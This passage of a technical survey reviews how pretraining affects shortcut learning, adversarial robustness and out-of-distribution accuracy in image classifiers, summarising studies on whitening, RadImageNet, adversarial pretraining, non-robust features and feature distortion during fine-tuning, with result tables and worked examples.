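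On real data, the team fine-tuned pretrained networks on biased datasets and then fitted a new head to the frozen features. Whitening significantly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (by 13.5 percentage points) and CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Unlike deep feature reweighting, whitening doesn't require knowing the shortcut or labeling the groups. Adding it to deep feature reweighting helped further on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

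Whitening works only when the shortcut lies in the large-variance directions, and the words that signal a contradiction in MultiNLI may not lie there. Those words can also be useful evidence about what a sentence means. Whitening also magnifies noise when the number of features is close to the number of examples, so the team used an adjusted estimate of the variances. For a linear model on centred data, whitening followed by L2 regularization is equivalent to the simplest form of spectral decoupling. Neither method can separate two cues that always occur together in fixed proportion.

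### Natural or medical images for pretraining

The choice of pretraining data also affects which shortcuts a fine-tuned network uses. In the doctoral thesis *From Cats to CTs*, Juodelyte (2024) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with those pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The two groups did about equally well on ordinary medical imaging tests.

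To test for shortcuts, Juodelyte and co-workers added a small text tag, slight smoothing or a faint noise pattern to a chosen share of the training images that showed disease. In the shifted test, this artifact appeared only in images without the disease, so an AUC far below 0.5 means that the network relied on the artifact.

On lung CT scans, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the tag became more common in the training images with disease. The RadImageNet network's AUC fell to 0.22, so it also relied heavily on the tag. The two networks differed more with smoothing, where the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 and the RadImageNet network's only from 0.83 to 0.60.

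The networks may have differed on the tag because letters help to identify some ImageNet classes, such as computer keyboards, but don't consistently help to identify RadImageNet classes. On chest X-rays, however, both networks relied on added noise to a similar extent, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. When the shortcut was the patient's gender, the RadImageNet network was better by only about 0.12 on average.

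On the CT task, the performance of networks trained from scratch deteriorated under the shift about as much as that of the ImageNet networks, so ImageNet pretraining gave no clear protection. On the X-ray task, the networks trained from scratch seemed robust, but mainly because they nearly always predicted no disease.

In the thesis, networks pretrained on ImageNet responded most to medium and fine detail, where the noise and smoothing artifacts also lie, while those pretrained on RadImageNet responded more to coarse patterns. Fine-tuning largely preserved these tendencies. A further experiment changed the pretraining images. Removing fine detail from ImageNet made the fine-tuned networks about as robust as the RadImageNet ones, or more so, and strengthening fine detail in RadImageNet made its networks vulnerable.

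This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect shortcut use. In the first of these changes, however, the network could not tell many ImageNet classes apart without fine detail, so the team also merged them into three. Having fewer classes may have contributed to the result. A network that ignores fine detail would also be a poor choice for detecting diseases that show up only in fine detail.

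### Counterexamples and the difficulty of the core feature

The number of counterexamples alone can't explain why pretraining helped on HANS but not on CelebA, because CelebA has more of them. Its counterexamples, blond men, make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images (0.85%), while MNLI has 727 counterexamples, or 0.19% of its training data.

A plausible explanation is that the two core features differ in difficulty. A network can learn to recognize blond hair from CelebA itself, so pretraining adds little. Learning how word order changes the meaning of a sentence is much harder, and BERT trained from scratch evidently learned too little of it from MNLI. On this view, pretraining reduces reliance on a shortcut most when the data contain enough counterexamples for a pretrained network but too few for one trained from scratch. CelebA would contain enough even for a network trained from scratch,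 and PAWS too few even for a pretrained one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also consider the language results compatible with their own, because a network that generalizes from a few exceptions is doing something close to extrapolation.

The X-ray results show that counterexamples aren't always necessary for reducing reliance on shortcuts. The skewed training sets contained none, yet X-ray pretraining improved on ImageNet pretraining even when every layer was fine-tuned. This is possible if pretraining has already made the signs of disease strong enough to compete with the patient's attributes.

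No experiment described here compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch at equal ID accuracy while separately varying the number of counterexamples and the difficulty of the core feature. The images that join a digit and a picture would suit such a test, because researchers can choose how often the digit disagrees with the label and replace the picture with a harder one.

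## Adversarial robustness and what pretraining passes on

Ordinary pretraining gives little protection against adversarial examples and can make a network easier to fool. Pretraining on adversarial examples helps much more, especially if fine-tuning uses them too.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on the worst altered version of each training example:

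min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and δ is the alteration, whose size may not exceed ε. The attacker solves the inner problem, and the engineer solves the outer one.

The inner problem has no exact solution for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original. After repeating this several times, engineers use the altered image for one ordinary training step. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, training this way takes at least ten times as long as usual.

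Adversarial training also seems to need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple data model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. They showed that the extra data is needed whatever the training algorithm or type of model. According to the summary of this result in the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), a linear classifier needs a constant number of examples for ordinary accuracy, but a number proportional to √d for the same accuracy under attack, where d is the number of input values.

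An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each input has 10,000 values. The centre of the positive class is +1 or −1 in each position, the centre of the negative class has the opposite signs, and every value contains random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. Trained on one example, it classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly. If an attacker can change each value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, accuracy falls to almost zero. Accuracy under this attack rises to about 29% with four training examples and about 99.6% with ten.

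The noise in the first example ends up in the weights. On an ordinary input, the resulting 10,000 small errors mostly cancel, but an attacker can shift every input value in the harmful direction at once. Training on more examples reduces the noise in the weights by averaging it out.

Image networks show a similar gap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks can reach 100% accuracy on adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% on adversarial versions of the test images. If lack of data causes this gap, pretraining might help close it.

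### Pretraining on adversarial examples

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. They trained a large convolutional network on adversarial versions of these photographs, then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five passes through the data at a low learning rate. They trained the networks that started from scratch for 100 passes. All attacks used the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

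| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining raised adversarial accuracy by 11.6 and 9.2 points while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. This supports the team's argument, in reply to He and colleagues, that pretraining can improve robustness even when it does not improve accuracy.

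The benefit of pretraining came mostly from features that are useful for many kinds of object, rather than from seeing more cats, ships and lorries. The team tested this by removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeating the experiment with a smaller network. Its adversarial accuracy was only 1.04 points lower than with all the classes.

Adversarially training only the head, with the pretrained layers frozen, gave an adversarial accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. This is slightly better than adversarially training a whole network from scratch, so the pretrained features must already have been fairly robust on images from a new source.

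All this depended on how the team pretrained the network. Pretraining without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness, even though the fine-tuning was adversarial. Pretraining on targeted attacks, which push an image towards one particular wrong class, didn't either. Only pretraining on untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, worked. The paper gives no figures for the failed versions, so it is hard to tell how badly they did.

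Recent theory also supports this. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that adapt to a new task from a few labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining, one such model can approach the best possible robustness on each new task, even though the examples it receives are unaltered. A model with standard pretraining cannot, no matter how large it is or how varied its pretraining tasks are. Adversarial pretraining can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, even with unlimited data.

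### Starting from an ordinary pretrained network

Most publicly available pretrained networks were never trained on adversarial examples, so it matters in practice whether they can serve as a starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, 2025) adversarially fine-tuned six of them on five datasets. Performance was often poor and sometimes close to chance, even on unaltered images.

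The attacks seem to delay learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first pass through the data. With attacks of up to 4/255, it began to rise only after about 10 passes on a dataset of varied objects, 25 on a dataset of car models and more than 30 on a dataset of aircraft models. Final results were worse when the delay was longer.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start with unaltered images and gradually raise the attack strength to its full value. The table shows the results for one pretrained transformer, Swin, under attacks of up to 4/255.

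| Dataset | Unaltered, constant attack strength | Adversarial, constant attack strength | Unaltered, gradual increase | Adversarial, gradual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Varied objects | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

The schedule fixed training on the aircraft and car datasets. On the other two datasets, it improved accuracy on unaltered images but slightly lowered adversarial accuracy. Some of the earlier failures of ordinary pretraining may therefore have come from the fine-tuning procedure. But these results don't include a comparison of ordinary pretrained weights with random or adversarially pretrained ones.

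*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranked networks with adversarial or ordinary pretraining after short fine-tuning with adversarial methods. Medium-sized networks with adversarial pretraining took the first three places, and the best large network with ordinary pretraining came sixth.

### Stronger attacks and later records

A weak attack can overstate a network's adversarial accuracy, because it may miss alterations that a stronger one would find. An outside researcher attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Hendrycks and colleagues from 1,000 random starting points per image, with 100 steps from each, which lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

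Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a more systematic test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the loss is then too small to guide the attack. AutoAttack combines two improved forms of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful alteration, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

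AutoAttack lowered accuracy by more than ten points from the published figure for 13 of the 49 non-random models in the study, in one case from 66.9% to 26.9%. The adversarially pretrained networks did much better under the attack, with 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. A standard adversarially trained network from 2018 reached 44.0% on CIFAR-10.

However, the same test shows that better training from scratch could recover most of the CIFAR-10 gain. A network by Rice, Wong and Kolter, trained without pretraining or extra data, reached 53.4%, 1.5 points below the pretrained one. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, their network reached only 19.0%, though it was also smaller. The two networks that beat the pretrained one on CIFAR-10 both used extra data.

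Results have since improved much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the usual ranking for such models, with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. The last column gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images between all the robust models for that dataset and ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

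| Dataset and attack limit | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These records and the newest models in the ranking date from 2024. In June 2026, *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) reported a CIFAR-10 result 0.6 points above the previous best among models that don't process the network's output. The method filters each image and adds noise before passing it to the network. It generally raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack, but by only 2 to 6 points under a version that needs more compute and is designed for defences that involve randomness.

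The new model used a sixth as much synthetic data as the previous best one. Recent progress on CIFAR-10 has relied heavily on generating more images for the task, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used images from another task. Both approaches fit the theory that adversarial training is limited by a lack of data.

### Non-robust features

Adversarial examples may also reflect something that networks learn correctly from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute them to non-robust features, which predict the label well but which tiny alterations can reverse. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

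min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)

is positive too. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a small image is on average 0.01 above its usual level in one class (y = 1) and 0.01 below it in the other (y = −1), and otherwise varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each value alone is a weak predictor of the class, but the sign of f(x), the sum of the values' deviations from their usual levels, predicts it correctly almost 99% of the time. The average of y · f(x) is about 31. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 can lower it by 96, which reverses the prediction.

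Ilyas and colleagues tested their idea by slightly altering each training image until a network assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then labelling the image with that class. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a network trained only on these images could classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. In the opposite experiment, they built images that kept mainly the robust features. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some resistance to attack.

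Other researchers have qualified this account:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, since one would then expect networks to learn good general representations from them alone.
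- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and exploit blind spots in one network's weights, a description that would also fit weight directions that training never reached.

### How ImageNet pretraining passes on weaknesses

If an ordinary pretrained network relies on non-robust features, a network fine-tuned from it may inherit them. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared 18-layer networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet, using no adversarial training at any stage. Their main attack was very weak, with a perturbation limit of 0.5 (evidently on a scale of 0 to 255), a sixteenth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

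| Dataset | From scratch, unaltered | From scratch, adversarial | Pretrained, unaltered | Pretrained, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% | 40.2% | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% | 56.0% | 92.0% | 27.9% |
| Cars | 74.5% | 53.6% | 81.3% | 18.6% |
| Food | 74.5% | 28.2% | 78.9% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 57.3% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Letters | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.9% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is the most informative because the two networks were equally accurate on unaltered images. Training only the head lowered adversarial accuracy further, to between 0% and 10.3% across the datasets. The result for letters may exaggerate the effect. The team made that dataset by shifting letters of the alphabet and adding random noise, so a network trained from scratch on it was also being trained to ignore small disturbances.

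Stronger attacks mostly confirmed the pattern, with an exception that the paper's text doesn't mention. Under AutoAttack with the same limit, the pretrained network did better than the one trained from scratch on flowers (11.4% against 3.5%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (0.4% against 18.6%).

To find out where the weakness came from, Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations, single patterns that each push almost any image towards a chosen class. They computed these patterns for the pretrained ImageNet network and added them to images from the new tasks. The patterns fooled the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on those trained from scratch. In a related test on the letters, patterns that fooled the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning. Both results suggest that the fine-tuned networks inherited the weakness rather than learning it from the new data.

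The patterns for a network trained from scratch on letters contained recognizable strokes of the target letter, while those for the fine-tuned network looked like noise.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a network falls back on non-robust features when its pretraining task is too hard for its size, and that the harm grows with the difference between the old task and the new one. Three observations support this:

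1. Adversarial accuracy fell by a larger proportion on datasets that the pretrained network represented less like ImageNet.
2. Larger networks passed on less weakness. Average adversarial accuracy rose from 16.7% with the smallest network to 29.6% with the largest.
3. An easier pretraining task gave more robust but less accurate networks. On pets, pretraining on ten kinds of ImageNet animal gave 75.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 17.0% on adversarial ones. Pretraining on the same number of CIFAR-10 images gave 62.9% and 26.5%.

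The last comparison varies image detail as well as difficulty. CIFAR-10 images are small and blurry, so a network trained on them may rely less on fine detail whether or not the task is easy. This alternative explanation is plausible because, in Juodelyte's experiments, removing fine detail from ImageNet made networks less prone to some shortcuts.

The team also measured how steeply the features change when an attacker alters an image:

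steepness = average over images of max over x′ near x of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f(x) is the list of features, the numerator adds up their changes and the denominator is the largest change to any input value. On letters, the steepness was 367.4 for a network trained on ImageNet and 32.9 for one trained on letters. A network whose features are simply larger numbers would also score higher, so the ratio of eleven to one is only a rough guide.

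### Adversarial training at one stage or both

Zhang and colleagues then added adversarial training to pretraining, fine-tuning or both, and tested the networks with the same weak attack.

| Stage with adversarial training | Pets, unaltered | Pets, adversarial | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.8% | 15.7% | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Pretraining only | 86.0% | 75.4% | 95.8% | 66.1% |
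| Fine-tuning only | 40.3% | 31.6% | 80.7% | 74.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 64.5% | 90.9% | 86.9% |

On the pets dataset, the smaller of the two, adversarial pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning worked best of these. Adversarial fine-tuning alone more than halved accuracy on unaltered images, and Ngnawé and colleagues saw a similar drop in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, which has far more images, adversarial training in both stages gave the highest adversarial accuracy. Zhang and colleagues improved on both results by combining adversarial pretraining with a fine-tuning penalty on steepness, reaching adversarial accuracies of 77.7% and 88.6%.

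Adversarial pretraining alone may not protect a network against larger alterations. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists three CIFAR-10 networks that had adversarial pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, with adversarial accuracies of only 3%, 6% and 18%. The paper's own method uses diffusion models for pretraining and no adversarial training, but it also falls short of the best defences.

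### Robust networks as a starting point for accuracy

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks transferred as well as ordinary networks or better, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet and higher ImageNet accuracy usually goes with better transfer. The result is also surprising because non-robust features help to predict labels, so a source network without them might be expected to transfer worse. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images for five of the paper's twelve datasets, where "robust" means adversarially pretrained.

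| Dataset | Head only, ordinary | Head only, robust | All layers, ordinary | All layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The advantage was large on some datasets when only the head was trained, and small or absent after full fine-tuning. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and segmenting objects in COCO and similar datasets.

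Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that increasing one during pretraining tends to reduce the other. In one network design, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks with the same robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. The team does not settle why robustness helps, but one possible reason is that robust features retain more of what people see in an image, since researchers can approximately reconstruct the image from them.

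Pretraining with strong attacks worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while attacks about ten times weaker worked best for the other datasets. A network trained to ignore small changes will also ignore small differences between classes, which matter more for telling aircraft models apart than for telling aircraft from cats. Shrinking all the images to CIFAR's size and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail, made the datasets behave much more alike.

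These experiments measured accuracy on new tasks, not resistance to attack. But they weaken one explanation from Zhang and colleagues, that inherited non-robust features contribute to the accuracy gains from pretraining, because adversarial pretraining, which discourages such features, often gave equal or better accuracy. Non-robust features may still help on some tasks.

### Whether adversarial and natural robustness share a cause

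Ordinary ImageNet pretraining improved accuracy on unfamiliar wildlife cameras in experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, but lowered adversarial accuracy in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. This suggests that natural shifts and adversarial attacks expose different flaws, since a change that repaired one weakness should usually repair the other if both had the same source. The evidence is not conclusive because the two teams used different networks and datasets.

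A feature can be robust to adversarial attacks but not to distribution shift, or the reverse. A tiny change to an image can't make grass look like sand, but a network that relies on grass to recognize cows is misled when a cow stands on a beach. The fine texture of the cow's coat may stay the same on the beach and yet be easy for an attacker to disguise. Adversarial training could therefore make a network rely less on the coat and more on the grass. According to earlier work by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features.

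Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examined when this happens. In their model, a linear classifier receives a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Each feature follows a Gaussian distribution around a mean of +μ or −μ. Its separability, μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, is high when the two means are far apart compared with the spread Σ. They keep the mathematics manageable by training one classifier on clean data, using it to alter the data, and training a second classifier on the result. They then test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature is uninformative.

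The alterations increased reliance on the spurious feature when it was easier to separate than the core feature and strongly correlated with the label. When the attack limited the change to each value separately, as in the CIFAR experiments, the alterations could also reduce that reliance. This happened when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Attacks that limit the total length of the change did not consistently reduce reliance in these cases.

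A rough calculation shows why. Measure a feature's signal by the average of its value times the label, which is μ₁ for the core feature and (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the spurious one. An attack that may change each value by ε lowers both signals by ε, so the weaker one loses a larger share. With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Core mean μ₁ | Spurious mean μ₂ | ζ | Core signal | Spurious signal | Ratio of spurious to core |
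|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.20 → 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 95% | 3.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.30 → 0.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.0 → 0.9 | 2.7 → 2.6 | 2.70 → 2.89 |

After the attack, the core feature is more useful to the classifier in the first two cases, and the spurious feature is more useful in the third.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two input values. Separability is hard to measure in real images, so an engineer can't easily tell in advance which case applies. By this analysis, adversarial training would be most likely to do harm when the shortcut is easy and nearly always right, which is also when gradient starvation is worst. Pretraining that makes the core feature easier to separate could determine whether adversarial training helps or harms under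 a natural shift, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

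## How fine-tuning can lose the benefit

Fine-tuning can damage pretrained features that would have helped with unfamiliar inputs. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. It reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 82% on STL, a separate image collection with nearly the same classes. STL's difficulty can't explain the whole drop, because linear probing in the same study reached 85% on STL with only 92% on CIFAR-10. Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning improved accuracy on familiar images but reduced it on unfamiliar ones.

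### How a new head distorts pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to a process they call feature distortion:

1. The engineer gives the network a new head with random or zero weights, so its first predictions have large errors.
2. Gradient descent reduces these errors by changing the head and the pretrained layers at the same time.
3. The pretrained layers change their response to the kinds of input in the fine-tuning data. Their response in directions that the data lack stays the same.
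4. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones that unfamiliar inputs produce.

They analyse a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns the input into k features and v is the head. With a squared loss, one step on an example (x, y) changes B by

ΔB = 2η · (y − v·Bx) · v xᵀ.

As in the theorem on starting weights, training never changes B's output for directions perpendicular to every training input. But in a two-layer model the head multiplies that output, so changing the head can still change the score.

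In an invented example, a network computes one feature from two input values, and its score is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head weight. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs v = 2. Every fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 2. Linear probing, which trains only v, finds v = 2 and gets every input right.

Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, while b₂ stays at 1. If the steps are very small, v² and b₁² change at the same rate, so b₁² − v² keeps its starting value. Training stops when v·b₁ = 2, and the result depends on where the head started:

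| Starting head | Final head v | Final b₁ | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2, from linear probing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.91 | 0.69 | 2 | 2.91 |

All four networks score the familiar input correctly, but only the one with the probed head correctly gives (0, 1) a score of 2 as well. Stopping early doesn't help. When the head starts at 0, the score for (0, 1) rises only to 1.25. The head would have to reach 2 to score this input correctly, but b₁ would then be 2.24 and the score for (1, 0) would be 4.47 instead of 2.

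The general theorem puts a lower limit on the OOD error at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here w\* is the correct rule, ε is the error of the pretrained features, and σ is the mean squared size of the OOD inputs in the direction where they are smallest. The constant c, between 0 and 1, measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions missing from the training data. Finally, φ measures how poorly the starting head v₀ matches the ideal head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

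If the pretrained features are perfect, ε is zero and linear probing has no OOD error, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some. If the features are poor, the theorem's lower bound on fine-tuning's OOD error falls below zero and is uninformative. Fine-tuning then does better on familiar data because it can correct the features. The proof covers only linear networks and guarantees errors in only some of the missing directions.

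### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on deep networks under ten shifts. They compared fine-tuning, linear probing, and a combination that first trains the head on frozen features and then fine-tunes the whole network. The table shows the averages and the results for four of the shifts.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
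| Average ID accuracy | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average OOD accuracy | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to its re-creation | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Sketches to other image styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

Linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the re-creations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals and so should contain few new directions. The average difference was 6.9 points, but the sketch dataset inflates it, because fine-tuning also did worse on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Without that dataset, the difference would be 5.0 points. Both methods still did better than training from scratch, so fine-tuning lost only part of the benefit of pretraining.

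Other tests supported the theory. When the team used OOD test data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. When they switched to a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar kinds of animal (71% against 66%), as the theory predicts for poor features.

The most direct test measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The familiar images' features moved farther, as predicted, but only 13% farther, whereas in the theory the missing directions don't change at all. A small difference is plausible because real images from a new source share many directions with the old ones, but it is weak evidence that distortion caused the whole loss.

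### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNet. (JFT is Google's internal set of 300 million images.) In both cases, effective robustness rose until the middle of fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on the re-creations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch showed no significant effective robustness at any point.

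OOD accuracy kept rising, but by less than the gain in ID accuracy predicted. The team's line for CIFAR-10 predicts 82.6% accuracy on the re-creation for a network with 92% ID accuracy, and 91.8% for one with 97%. Suppose a network has 92% ID and 85% OOD accuracy halfway through fine-tuning, and 97% and 91.8% at the end. Its OOD accuracy has risen by 6.8 points, but its effective robustness has fallen from 2.4 points to zero.

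Whether a pretrained model is robust therefore depends on how far fine-tuning has gone and which shift the test uses. CLIP has effective robustness without fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned version may have none. Fine-tuning doesn't always remove all of it, though. One of the JFT networks still had some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at the end of fine-tuning, and fine-tuned networks in other studies kept some on iWildCam and ImageNet Sketch.

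Larger and more varied pretraining datasets raised the peak but did not prevent the decline. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, in which models with more diverse pretraining lost more of their OOD generalization when fine-tuned.

Feature distortion can't explain everything that Andreassen and colleagues observed. A CLIP model with a linear probe had no effective robustness on the re-creation of ImageNet, even though its features had not changed. Preserving accuracy on the pretraining task didn't help either. Fine-tuning an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

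### Probing before fine-tuning

If a badly fitting head causes the distortion, training the head first should prevent much of it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the combined method moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning and had the best average accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives two reasons the features move less. Probing makes the head's predictions accurate, so the errors are smaller, and it also makes the head's weights larger. With larger weights, a smaller change in the features presumably produces the same change in the score.

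Smaller feature changes do not make a network better in every respect. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared the three methods on other safety measures, including calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The table shows calibration error on OOD data in percentage points; lower is better.

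| Training data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Sketches | 36.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Kinds of animal | 7.1 | 8.8 | 12.6 |

Probing before fine-tuning ranked first of the three methods on average for ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, but ordinary fine-tuning ranked first for adversarial accuracy. On CIFAR-10, probing first also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on one OOD test (87.8% compared with 89.6%) and only slightly better on the other (85.8% compared with 85.5%).

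Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a linear probe can favour simple features, and that fine-tuning then stays too close to the probe to learn harder ones. The combined method barely changed the features on the sketches and animals, with before-and-after similarities of 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but CIFAR-10 required larger changes. The team therefore modified the probing stage to discourage simple features, which somewhat improved safety and OOD accuracy.

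### Training only some of the layers

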